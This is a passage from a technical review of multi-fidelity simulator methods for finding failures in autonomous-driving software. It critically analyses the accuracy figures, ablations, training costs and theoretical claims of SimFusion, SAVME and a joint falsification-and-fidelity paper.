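3. Start the search with a genetic algorithm, which produces new scenarios by recombining and slightly changing the most dangerous ones so far.
4. Run a new scenario in the low-fidelity simulator if its predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8. Otherwise run it in the high-fidelity simulator.
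5. Rank the scenario by its result, whichever simulator produced it, and return to step 3 until the time is up.
6. Rerun the low-fidelity failures in the high-fidelity simulator to confirm them.

A scenario with a predicted probability of agreement of 0.7 goes to the high-fidelity simulator, even though the two simulators are more likely than not to agree. For emergency braking, the classifier uses the seven most similar training scenarios. If each counts equally, the simulators must have agreed on at least six of them for the new scenario to avoid the high-fidelity simulator, because five out of seven is only 0.71.

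The rule does not depend on how promising a scenario is or how much time the low-fidelity run would save. Sorokin and colleagues used the same threshold for both of their driving stacks, even though the ratio of run times between the simulators was 1.8 for one and 4 for the other. They chose the threshold with the Youden index, which adds the share of agreements and the share of disagreements that the classifier identifies correctly. The index gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, although trusting a wrong low-fidelity pass can make the search miss a failure, while sending an agreement to the high-fidelity simulator wastes some seconds.

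Step 5 compares values from two simulators as if they came from one. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that this can affect the ranking of scenarios. They found that the minimum distances differed less between the two simulators when both runs failed than when both passed.

SimFusion also keeps its classifier fixed during the search. In the method of Shahrooei and colleagues, every high-fidelity run changes the predictions for similar scenarios. In SimFusion, a high-fidelity failure only steers the genetic algorithm towards similar scenarios, so if the classifier wrongly predicts agreement in some region, it keeps sending scenarios from that region to the low-fidelity simulator. As the search moves towards failures, the scenarios it tests also move away from the mix in the training data.

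### What the accuracy figures leave open

Sorokin and colleagues trained classifiers on 592 pairs of runs across three driving scenarios and report F₁ scores of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.75. F₁ is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted agreements that are real) and recall (the share of real agreements that the classifier finds).

The F₁ score is a weak test when the simulators agree on most scenarios. If they agree on 78.5%, a rule that always predicts agreement has a precision of 0.785, a recall of 1 and an F₁ score of 0.88. If they agree on 62.3%, its F₁ score is 0.77. At both of these rates, which come from the text of the paper, the rule would match or beat the trained classifiers. But the rule would send every scenario to the low-fidelity simulator, and searches that did so found the fewest failures.

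A check during the searches gave a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.72 for emergency braking, compared with 0.79 and 0.97 on the training data. About a quarter of the predicted agreements were therefore wrong. Sorokin and colleagues say the check covered ten scenarios per configuration, but no fraction with a denominator of ten or less rounds to 0.76, so they must have used more scenarios or averaged several figures.

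The agreement rates are uncertain because the main text and a footnote contradict each other. According to the main text, the simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, the stack in the braking tests, and on 62.3% for FrenetiX, the other stack. It also describes missed failures as much more common than false alarms. The footnote gives precision and recall separately for passes and failures, which is enough to calculate the shares of all four joint outcomes. Those shares imply 62% agreement for Autoware Mini and 78.5% for FrenetiX, the reverse of the main text, and more false alarms than missed failures for both stacks. Neither account is therefore a sound basis for a conclusion.

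What the classifier learns depends on which type of disagreement is more common. Only 1.7% of the paired scenarios failed in both simulators, so if most disagreements are missed failures, "disagree" means almost the same as "fails in the high-fidelity simulator", and the classifier is close to an ordinary predictor of those failures. If most disagreements are false alarms, its main benefit is to keep the search from following failures that are not real.

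### The surrogate it competes with

Sorokin and colleagues argue that agreement between simulators is easier to learn than a driving system's behaviour. To support this, they compare SimFusion with a surrogate method from *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023). That method uses only one simulator and skips a run when a predicted robustness value is far enough from zero.

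Suppose the surrogate has a typical error of 0.3. If it predicts 0.8 for a scenario, the value probably lies between 0.5 and 1.1, so the search records a pass without running the simulator. If it predicts 0.2, the range is −0.1 to 0.5, so the search runs the simulator. Jodat and colleagues then use the new result to improve the surrogate. They train several types of surrogate at once and use the one that is currently most accurate for each prediction.

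Jodat and colleagues developed the method for a different purpose, to explain spurious failures, which arise because the test itself is unreasonable. For example, an autopilot will fail to reach a required altitude if the pilot holds the aircraft's nose down and the throttle almost closed. Finding the rules behind such failures takes many labelled tests, and the surrogate supplies labels without a simulation for each one. They measured the accuracy of the resulting rules, which averaged 83%, but did not measure the number of failures found per hour.

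The version in the SimFusion comparison may be weaker than the original. Sorokin and colleagues describe a single regression model trained before the search, and they do not mention improving it with new results. They set the margin equal to the model's mean absolute error, which is rather narrow. If errors are normally distributed, a scenario whose predicted value is exactly one margin above zero still has a 21% chance of failing.

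The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of predicting agreement, because SimFusion has a second simulator and a classifier, while the baseline has one simulator and a regression model. A classifier trained on the same runs to predict high-fidelity failure directly, and used to choose between the same two simulators, would show whether agreement is the better thing to predict.

### Failures found in three scenarios

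The tests covered emergency braking and a cut-in by a slower vehicle, both with Autoware Mini, and a motorway lane change with FrenetiX. Each method ran six times per scenario. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per search and, in brackets, the search time per failure.

| Scenario | Hours per search | Low fidelity only | High fidelity only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
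| Emergency braking | 3 | 17 (648 s) | 76 (142 s) | 164 (66 s) | 247 (44 s) |
| Cut-in | 2.5 | 0 | 129 (70 s) | 88 (103 s) | 177 (51 s) |
| Lane change | 6 | 6 (3,503 s) | 16 (1,336 s) | 37 (592 s) | 44 (493 s) |

SimFusion found 3.2 times as many failures as high-fidelity testing did for braking, 1.4 times as many for the cut-in and 2.7 times for the lane change. The paper's overall figure of 2.1 is the ratio of the average counts, so the braking results influence it most.

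Sorokin and colleagues report that SimFusion improves significantly on the best baseline in every scenario, but their figures for individual searches do not support this for the lane change. The six surrogate searches found 16, 22, 28, 47, 50 and 56 failures, and the six SimFusion searches found between 37 and 48. A randomly chosen SimFusion search beats a randomly chosen surrogate search only 56% of the time, counting a tie as half. SimFusion's results varied less, but six searches of each kind do not show that it finds more failures.

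SimFusion made 3,085 high-fidelity runs during its searches, 31% fewer than the 4,500 in the high-fidelity searches. That count leaves out the reruns that confirmed low-fidelity failures and the 592 high-fidelity runs in the training data. Including the training runs would reduce the saving to 18%.

The search times also leave out those reruns. For braking, SimFusion made 1,011 low-fidelity runs over its six searches. Even if each had needed a 30-second rerun, the time per failure would have risen only from 44 to about 64 seconds. SimFusion made only 1,447 high-fidelity runs during these searches but had 1,481 confirmed failures, so at least 34 failures came from low-fidelity runs, even if every high-fidelity run failed. More plausibly, hundreds of the failures did, although the low-fidelity search confirmed failures in only 2.5% of its runs. The paper does not explain why SimFusion's rate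 would be so much higher.

### Faster runs explain little of the gain

SimFusion is meant to save time on scenarios where the simulators agree, so that the search can run more scenarios. The next table shows how many more it ran.

| Scenario | Runs per search, high fidelity only | Runs per search, SimFusion | Share that failed, high fidelity only | Share that failed, SimFusion | SimFusion runs in high fidelity |
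|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 360 | 410 | 21% | 60% | 59% |
| Cut-in | 320 | 305 | 40% | 58% | 72% |
| Lane change | 70 | 118 | 23% | 37% | 46% |

In the cut-in tests, SimFusion ran slightly fewer scenarios than the high-fidelity search but found more failures. In the braking tests, it ran 14% more scenarios, and the share that failed almost tripled. The lane-change tests were the only ones in which additional runs contributed about half of the increase in failures.

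The surrogate results for braking show the same thing. The surrogate search tested only 310 scenarios in three hours, fewer than the high-fidelity search did, so it cannot have skipped many simulations. It still found more than twice as many failures. Something other than saved simulation time must have made both methods more productive than the high-fidelity search, and the study does not identify it.

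One possible explanation is that once a genetic algorithm finds a failing scenario, it produces many similar ones, and each counts as a separate failure. A braking search produces 20 scenarios per generation. If every scenario fails from the 15th generation on, a search of 18 generations counts 80 failures. If every scenario fails from the 9th on, a search of 20 generations counts 240. A threefold difference in the count could therefore come largely from reaching the same region six generations earlier.

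The variety of the failures gives some support to this explanation. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures by features such as speed and minimum distance, and measured the share of groups each method reached. For braking, SimFusion reached 94% and high-fidelity testing 60%, a much smaller gap than in their failure counts. The figures were 100% and 83% for the cut-in, and 88% and 77% for the lane change. SimFusion's braking failures were also the least evenly spread among the groups, with an entropy score of 43 compared with 80 for high-fidelity testing, so many were of the same few kinds. Still, SimFusion reached the most groups in every scenario, which is better evidence of its value to a tester than the raw counts.

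### Choosing the simulator at random

Sorokin and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a random choice between the two simulators and left everything else unchanged. With Autoware Mini, SimFusion found 17% more failures than this random version, and with FrenetiX it found 22% more. They report that both differences are statistically significant and conclude in the abstract that the gains come from the learned agreement model, not simply from combining two simulators.

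However, the same figures suggest that, for both Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, random choice provided roughly 70% of SimFusion's improvement over high-fidelity testing and the classifier added the remaining 30%. Over both Autoware Mini scenarios, SimFusion found 2.07 times as many failures as high-fidelity testing and 1.17 times as many as random choice, so random choice found about 1.8 times as many as high-fidelity testing. With FrenetiX, the corresponding ratios of 2.71 and 1.22 give about 2.2 for random choice.

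The Autoware Mini figure is an average, and the results for each scenario could differ widely. If the 17% applied equally to both scenarios, random choice would have found about 2.8 times as many failures as high-fidelity testing for braking but only 1.2 times as many for the cut-in.

Even the remaining 30% may not come entirely from choosing the right scenarios for each simulator. Sorokin and colleagues do not state what share of the random runs used the high-fidelity simulator. SimFusion used it for 62% of its runs overall, and for between 46% and 72% depending on the scenario. If random choice used each simulator half the time, the two searches differed both in how many high-fidelity runs they made and in which scenarios received them. Comparing SimFusion with a random rule that uses the same shares would separate these effects. Testing several shares would also show how well a fixed mixture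 can do.

It is also unclear why random mixing helps so much. Most low-fidelity runs reveal no failure, and for braking they take more than half as long as high-fidelity runs. Switching between simulators may keep the genetic algorithm from settling too early on one kind of scenario, because a scenario that ranks high in one simulator may rank lower in the other. If so, other ways of adding variety might help a high-fidelity search just as much, without a second simulator.

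### What the training data costs

Unlike a random rule, SimFusion needs training data from paired runs before it can start. Collecting these runs took 7.4 hours for Autoware Mini. Sorokin and colleagues divide that time among the failures from six braking searches, which raises the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

With n searches sharing the training data, the time per failure is about

44 + 108/n seconds.

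For a single search this gives 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds of high-fidelity testing, which needs no training. With two searches the figure drops to 98 seconds, so in this comparison the time spent on training data is recovered by the second search.

SimFusion takes much longer to make up for its training time when the alternative is random choice. If the 17% advantage holds for braking, random choice needs about 51 seconds per failure, while SimFusion needs 62 when its training time is spread over six searches. SimFusion would have to use the same training data for 15 searches to come out ahead. The 7.4 hours may also cover the cut-in scenario, and counting only half of them toward braking would lower the break-even point to eight searches. Under either assumption, a tester with time for six braking searches would have found more failures by choosing the simulator at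 random and using the training time for more searches.

Whether 15 searches is realistic depends on what the tester can reuse. The six searches in the study repeated the same test to measure variation. A development team would more often change the driving software between searches, and a new version may fail in different places. The old classifier could then be wrong about where the simulators agree, and the team would have to collect at least some new pairs. A new type of scenario has different parameters, so it needs a new classifier.

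The comparison with the surrogate has a similar problem. Sorokin and colleagues report that the surrogate method takes 99 seconds per failure with training included, 37 seconds more than SimFusion. The surrogate searches found 984 failures, so this figure implies about nine hours of training. But the surrogate is trained only on the high-fidelity half of the same pairs, and collecting both halves took 7.4 hours. If a high-fidelity run takes 1.8 times as long as a low-fidelity one, the high-fidelity half would take about 4.8 hours, which gives 83 seconds per failure. SimFusion would still take less time per failure, but about a quarter less instead of 37% less.

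### Failures that low-fidelity passes hid

Sorokin and colleagues sampled scenarios that SimFusion had run only in the low-fidelity simulator, where they had passed, and reran them in the high-fidelity one. In the rerun, 20% of the braking scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed. Sorokin and colleagues do not give the sample size, so these percentages could be imprecise.

Since SimFusion uses the low-fidelity simulator's verdict only when the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, fewer than 20% of those verdicts should be wrong on average. The braking result is at that limit, which suggests the classifier was somewhat overconfident there. If the sample was representative, SimFusion missed up to about 200 braking failures over its six searches, compared with the 1,481 it found. For the lane change, it missed up to about 60 and found 263.

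Where the missed failures are matters more than how many there are. If they are close to failures the search has already found, the tester loses little, but if they form a separate region where the classifier wrongly predicts agreement, the search may never find them. For example, it could miss a failure to detect an unusual pedestrian if none of the training pairs included such a pedestrian. SimFusion's tests provide little evidence about this risk for camera-based networks, because Autoware Mini detected obstacles from laser-scanner data and FrenetiX is a motion planner.

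Unlike SimFusion, MFBO-Drive forces some runs at its highest fidelity during the search. SimFusion could do the same by rerunning a random tenth of its low-fidelity passes at high fidelity and retraining the classifier on the results. For braking, this would add at most about 100 high-fidelity runs over six searches, or 50 minutes out of 18 hours. If 20% of them failed, finding each failure would take about 150 seconds, close to the 142 seconds per failure for high-fidelity testing. Each failure would also be a training example that the classifier had gotten wrong.

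## Learning which simulator settings are fast and accurate enough

SimFusion and most of the other methods so far start with simulators someone has already chosen. Often a tester has only one detailed simulator with many settings, such as image resolution, lighting effects and the number of laser points per scan. Lowering some of these settings makes runs faster, but the tester needs a combination that saves time without changing which tests pass or fail. Sixteen settings with three values each have about 43 million combinations, too many to try one by one.

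*SAVME* (Schlichting et al., 2023) presents a method that learns such a combination from paired runs. The method treats the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates. Each round works as follows.

1. Draw a value for every setting, favouring values that have done well so far.
2. Run a scenario twice, once at full fidelity and once with the drawn settings.
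3. Count a success if the two verdicts match and the run with the drawn settings stays within a time limit. Otherwise count a loss.
4. Add the success or loss to the record of each value that took part.

The method keeps a beta distribution for each value of each setting. This is a probability distribution over a success rate between 0 and 1, and its density at x is proportional to

x^(a − 1) · (1 − x)^(b − 1).

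Setting a = b = 1 gives a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely. Each success adds 1 to a, and each loss adds 1 to b, so after 8 successes and 2 losses, a is 9 and b is 3. The most probable success rate is then (a − 1)/(a + b − 2) = 0.8. The mean is 0.75, and there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 0.53 and 0.92.

The method chooses a value by Thompson sampling. It draws one random success rate from each value's distribution and picks the value with the highest draw. Suppose the choice is between the value above and one with 1 success and 1 loss. The method picks the second value about 18% of the time, because its true rate could still be high. If the second value had 10 successes and 10 losses, the method would pick it only about 7% of the time. The method therefore keeps testing uncertain values and gradually stops testing poor ones.

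A run that exceeds the time limit counts as unsuccessful even if its verdict is right, and finishing well within the limit earns no extra reward. The learner therefore prefers the most accurate settings within the limit, which may not be the best for finding failures. Suppose 17% of scenarios fail, and two combinations of settings both meet the limit. The first takes 25% of the full running time and flags 90% of the failures, and 90% of its flags are correct. The second takes 5% of the time, and both its percentages are 80%. The learner would prefer the first because it agrees with full fidelity more often (97% against 93%). But with search-then-replay, each confirmed failure takes as much time as 2.7 full-fidelity runs with the first combination and 1.6 with the second.

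### Learning the scenarios at the same time

In parallel, a second learner learns which scenario parameters tend to cause failures. This makes the search more productive, and it can also affect what the first learner learns about the settings.

A single success rate can make uninformative settings look accurate, because it depends on how many of the scenarios fail at full fidelity. If 17% of random scenarios fail, settings under which the car never fails would still give the right verdict 83% of the time. That is above the 0.8 in the worked example, even though these settings cannot reveal any failures. If the paired runs instead use failure-prone scenarios, and 74% of them fail, the same settings would be right only 26% of the time, but settings under which the car always fails would be right 74% of the time. Measuring the success rate separately for scenarios that fail at full fidelity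 and those that pass would expose both faults.

The mix of scenarios also changes during training. A setting value whose successes came mostly early, on scenarios that nearly all passed, can still have a high success rate after the search has moved to harder ones. Discounting old results would help but would leave the learner with less data.

### Dividing the eighteenfold speed-up

Schlichting and colleagues tested the method on a driving stack with camera and lidar (laser-scanner) sensors, in a simulator with 16 fidelity settings. They report that it found failures up to 18 times as fast as a baseline that ran uniformly random scenarios at full fidelity. This speedup combines the gains from using faster settings and from choosing which scenarios to run, since the baseline did neither.

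We can roughly divide their improvement into a gain from faster runs and a gain from more frequent failures. Runs with the learned settings were about 4 times as fast as full-fidelity runs, and the share of runs that failed rose from 0.17 to 0.74, a factor of about 4.4. Multiplying the two factors gives about 17, close to the reported figure. The table gives the time per failure as a multiple of the time one full-fidelity run takes. We calculated its two middle rows by assuming that neither gain affects the other. The last column adds a full-fidelity rerun for every failure found with fast settings, and assumes that all of these reruns fail too.

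| Scenarios | Settings | Time per run | Share that fail | Time per failure | Time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | full fidelity | 1 | 0.17 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Uniform | learned | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Learned | full fidelity | 1 | 0.74 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Learned | learned | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1.34 |

Better scenario sampling therefore contributes slightly more to the speed-up than faster simulation does. A guided search at full fidelity, such as ordinary Bayesian optimisation, would have been a much stronger baseline. If that baseline had the same failure rate of 0.74, the speed-up would have been about 4.

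If the tester wants to confirm every failure, the fast settings save almost no time once the scenario learner is working well. When three runs in four fail, rerunning every failure at full fidelity takes about as long as running every scenario that way from the start. When scenarios are sampled uniformly instead, the fast settings still cut the time per confirmed failure by more than half. With a learner that finds many failures, the tester could still save time by confirming only a sample of them, or one from each group of similar failures.

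Training time also reduces the gain. The method caught up with the baseline after 50 to 80 minutes. While the method is still making paired runs, the fast settings cannot save any time, because every pair includes a full-fidelity run. Any lead in that phase must come from the scenario learner.

Training is more worthwhile if the tester can reuse the settings. On new types of scenario, the search found 50% to 100% more failures when it started with the learned settings than when it started without them. This is much less than 18 times as many, probably partly because the search has to learn each new type's failure-prone parameters from scratch. It is still useful evidence that the settings also suit scenarios other than those on which the method learned them.

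One setting, a rate that is 10 Hz at full fidelity, may account for most of the speedup. The method learned to lower it to 2 Hz with every time budget in the study. If running time were proportional to this rate, as Osikowicz and colleagues found for frame rate in MetaDrive, this change alone would make runs 5 times as fast. A fixed overhead of about 6% of a full-fidelity run would explain why the observed runs were only 4 times as fast. A search that lowered only this rate would show how much the other 15 settings add.

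The lower rate also makes the simulation coarser, since a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres between updates at 2 Hz, compared with 1.5 metres at 10 Hz. This will not change the test result when the car has 30 metres to spare, but it could when the car would otherwise stop 2 metres short of a pedestrian.

### Settings that depend on each other

Keeping a separate record for each value of each setting makes learning feasible. Sixteen settings with three values each need only 48 beta distributions, instead of one for each of the 43 million combinations. This assumes that settings act independently, which Schlichting and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

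Two of the paper's own settings are not independent. One sets the level of bloom, the glow that a renderer adds around bright lights, and another disables bloom. When bloom is off, its level has no effect, so the learner wrongly attributes results to the level. This wastes some data but probably does little other harm.

Sensors that back each other up could cause a more serious error. Suppose the car detects a pedestrian if either its camera or its lidar gives good data, and simulating both at high quality always exceeds the time limit. The table gives the success rate of each combination.

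| | Low-resolution camera | High-resolution camera |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse lidar | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dense lidar | 0.9 | 0 |

If the learner has tried all four combinations equally often, sparse lidar has an average success rate of 0.7 and dense lidar 0.45. The averages for low and high camera quality are also 0.7 and 0.45, so the learner chooses low quality for both sensors. That combination succeeds only half the time, although two others succeed 90% of the time. Further runs would reveal the problem only slowly, because each setting's average still includes results from the other combinations.

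Hill, Nassif and colleagues studied the same trade-off on web pages in *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (2017). They used Thompson sampling to choose among 48 possible layouts of a message on Amazon's website, varying its title, image and three other parts. One version of the algorithm learned the effect of each part independently, and another also modelled interactions between pairs of parts. In a 12-day test on desktop browsers, both versions settled on the same layout, the independent one after 3 days and the pairwise one after 9. The researchers found no significant interactions in that test, but found significant pairwise interactions in a later test on mobile devices.

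Hill and colleagues found in simulations that a model without interactions learned quickly but stopped improving too early when interactions were strong. It did better than the pairwise model when there were no interactions. They recommend including pairwise interactions because a tester can rarely know beforehand how strong the interactions are.

That advice is harder to follow with a driving simulator, which provides much less data. The web test showed tens of thousands of messages a day for each version. Sixteen simulator settings with three values each have 1,080 pairs of values, but if one paired run takes 30 seconds, 80 minutes of training allows only 160 paired runs. An engineer could instead deal with the few interactions that are obvious from how the simulator works. For example, merging the two bloom settings into one, with the values "off", "low" and "high", removes the dependence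 between them. Testing the final combination on new scenarios would catch other interactions. If the verdicts agree in all of 30 new paired runs, the engineer can be 95% confident that they differ in fewer than about 10% of such scenarios.

### One combination for every scenario

The method also learns a single distribution over settings and uses it for every scenario, so it does not raise the fidelity when a scenario comes close to failing. SimFusion, by contrast, chooses a simulator for each scenario. A high average success rate can hide poor accuracy on borderline scenarios. If the fast settings agree with full fidelity in 99% of clear-cut scenarios but only 60% of borderline ones, and a tenth of the scenarios are borderline, the overall rate is about 95%. As a search moves towards the boundary, more of its scenarios are borderline, and the rate falls towards 60%.

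Sorokin and colleagues say that their low-fidelity and high-fidelity simulators usually agreed in ordinary driving and disagreed mainly in safety-critical situations. Their published agreement figures contradict each other, but it is plausible, as they suggest, that simplified sensing and dynamics reproduce ordinary driving fairly well and that the simplifications matter more when the car has to react quickly.

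The best settings can depend on the input in other kinds of software too. In *Input Sensitivity on the Performance of Configurable Systems*, Lesoil, Acher and colleagues (2021) made almost two million measurements on eight programs, including a compiler, a database and a video encoder. They found that changing the input can alter or even reverse the effect of an option. For example, one configuration of the video encoder may compress one video better than a second configuration does, but compress another video worse. They measured speed and file size rather than safety verdicts, so their results don't show how large the effect is in a driving simulator.

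A tester could group similar scenarios and learn settings for each group, but splitting 160 paired runs among four groups would leave only 40 for each. Hill and colleagues simulated an approach that needs less data, in which all contexts share one model with extra terms for how each context changes the effect of an option. This model did better than one that ignored context when context had a strong influence, and could do slightly worse when the influence was weak.

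A Gaussian process can also learn how settings depend on each other and on the scenario. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimisation with Continuous Approximations* treats several approximation settings as one fidelity space. In its example of tuning a machine-learning model, the two settings are the amount of training data and the number of training iterations. Image resolution and update rate would fit into such a space. Switches such as "disable bloom" are either on or off, so they would need a different kind of kernel.

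A simpler remedy is to keep the single combination of settings and rerun a scenario at full fidelity whenever its robustness value is close to zero. This would catch many borderline errors, but it would miss a perception failure if the scenario passes by a wide margin under the fast settings.

### When full fidelity disagrees with itself

Paired runs can also disagree because a simulator does not always give the same result. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation in CARLA across repeated tests with the same initial conditions. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Motion Control* (2024), Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues ran an identical simulation 30 times. The results varied even without sensor noise, partly because the program's components ran asynchronously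 and their computation times varied.

Suppose a borderline scenario fails in 30% of repeated full-fidelity runs. Two runs agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so even perfect settings would incur a loss in 42% of paired runs of that scenario. These losses affect good and bad settings alike, so they mostly slow learning. Running some scenarios twice at full fidelity would show the best agreement any settings could achieve.

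In an asynchronous simulator, changing the settings also changes how long each component takes to compute. Turning off a slow-to-render visual effect could therefore alter the car's behaviour by changing the timing, even if the effect makes no difference to what the car detects.

### A theory of joint optimisation

The search for failures and the search for settings are also the subject of a theoretical paper. Baheri and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Joint Falsification and Fidelity Settings Optimization for Validation of Safety-Critical Systems*, combine them as two nested loops. For given settings f, the inner loop looks for the worst scenario,

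e*(f) = argmin over e of ρ(e; f).

The outer loop looks for the settings that best reproduce the high-fidelity simulator,

f* = argmin over f of Σ ℓ( ξ_H(p), ξ_L(p; f) ).

Here p is a sampled set of parameters for a driving task, ξ_H and ξ_L are the trajectories from the two simulators, and the sum is over all samples. The loss ℓ measures how much the trajectories differ, for example by the mean squared difference over time.

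Baheri and Kochenderfer aim to reduce computation, but their outer objective has no term for running time. If the allowed settings include full fidelity, the loss there is zero, so a faster setting cannot score better. SAVME avoids this problem with its time limit. A tester could also add running time to the loss, multiplied by a weight that sets how much error is acceptable for each second saved.

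The connection between the loops is also weaker in the equations than in the text. In the text, the outer loop uses the counterexamples from the inner loop and concentrates fidelity where the simulators differ most. But e*(f) does not appear in the outer objective, so a tester could solve the outer problem without looking for failures. The equation also selects one f for all the samples, as SAVME does. Using the inner loop's counterexamples as some of the samples p would connect the loops, but f would still be a compromise across all the samples.

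Choosing settings by trajectory error can also lead to the wrong choice. If the car must stay 1 metre from a pedestrian, a difference of 0.2 metres can turn a pass at 1.1 metres into a failure at 0.9. A difference of 5 metres on an empty road produces a much larger loss but doesn't change whether the car passes.

The paper presents six theorems.

| Theorem | Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
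| 1 | Small changes in the scenario change robustness by a limited amount, and small changes in the trajectories change the loss by a limited amount | assumed, not derived |
| 2 | The joint search converges to an optimal solution | Theorem 1 and unspecified "suitable conditions" on the search algorithm |
| 3 | Small changes in the settings change robustness by a limited amount | a property that the proof attributes to Theorem 1, which covers only changes in the scenario |
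| 4 | A function S(f) describes how the worst robustness value changes with the settings | a definition, which requires a derivative |
| 5 | The total number of samples is n · K₁ · K₂ | strong convexity, and n samples in every iteration |
| 6 | Bayesian optimisation finds the best settings, and its total regret after T iterations grows no faster than √T | properties of Gaussian processes |

The property in Theorem 1, Lipschitz continuity, means that robustness changes by at most a constant times the change in the scenario. Learned perception can violate it, since a very small change in an image can flip a classifier's output. Theorem 3 is of little use for on/off settings, because they can't change by a small amount.

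The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that each loop reaches a stationary point, where small changes bring no improvement. Such a point may be only a local minimum. If robustness there is above zero, the search stops without finding any failures that exist elsewhere.

Theorem 5 makes the even stronger assumption that the function is strongly convex. Such a function has a single lowest point and rises in every direction from it, but the braking example had separate failures below 10 and above 45 km/h. The theorem's formula for the number of runs multiplies the K₁ iterations of the inner loop by the K₂ iterations of the outer loop and the n samples per iteration. With 100 inner iterations, 20 outer ones and one sample per iteration, the search needs 2,000 runs. When results are random, the paper's bound gives an n of 738 for a Lipschitz constant of 1, an allowed error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding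 it, which raises the total to almost 1.5 million.

The proof of Theorem 6 seems to mix up minimising and maximising. It defines regret as the loss at the best settings minus the loss at the chosen ones, which can never be positive because the best settings have the lowest loss. Reversing the sign would fix the definition, but the proof's acquisition function would need the same correction because it favours settings with a high predicted loss.

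Baheri and Kochenderfer leave experiments to future work. A useful first test would compare the nested search with a simpler procedure that learns the settings once, from a small set of paired runs, and then keeps them fixed while searching for failures. The nested version restarts the inner search whenever the settings change, so it would have to find much better settings to make up for the extra runs.
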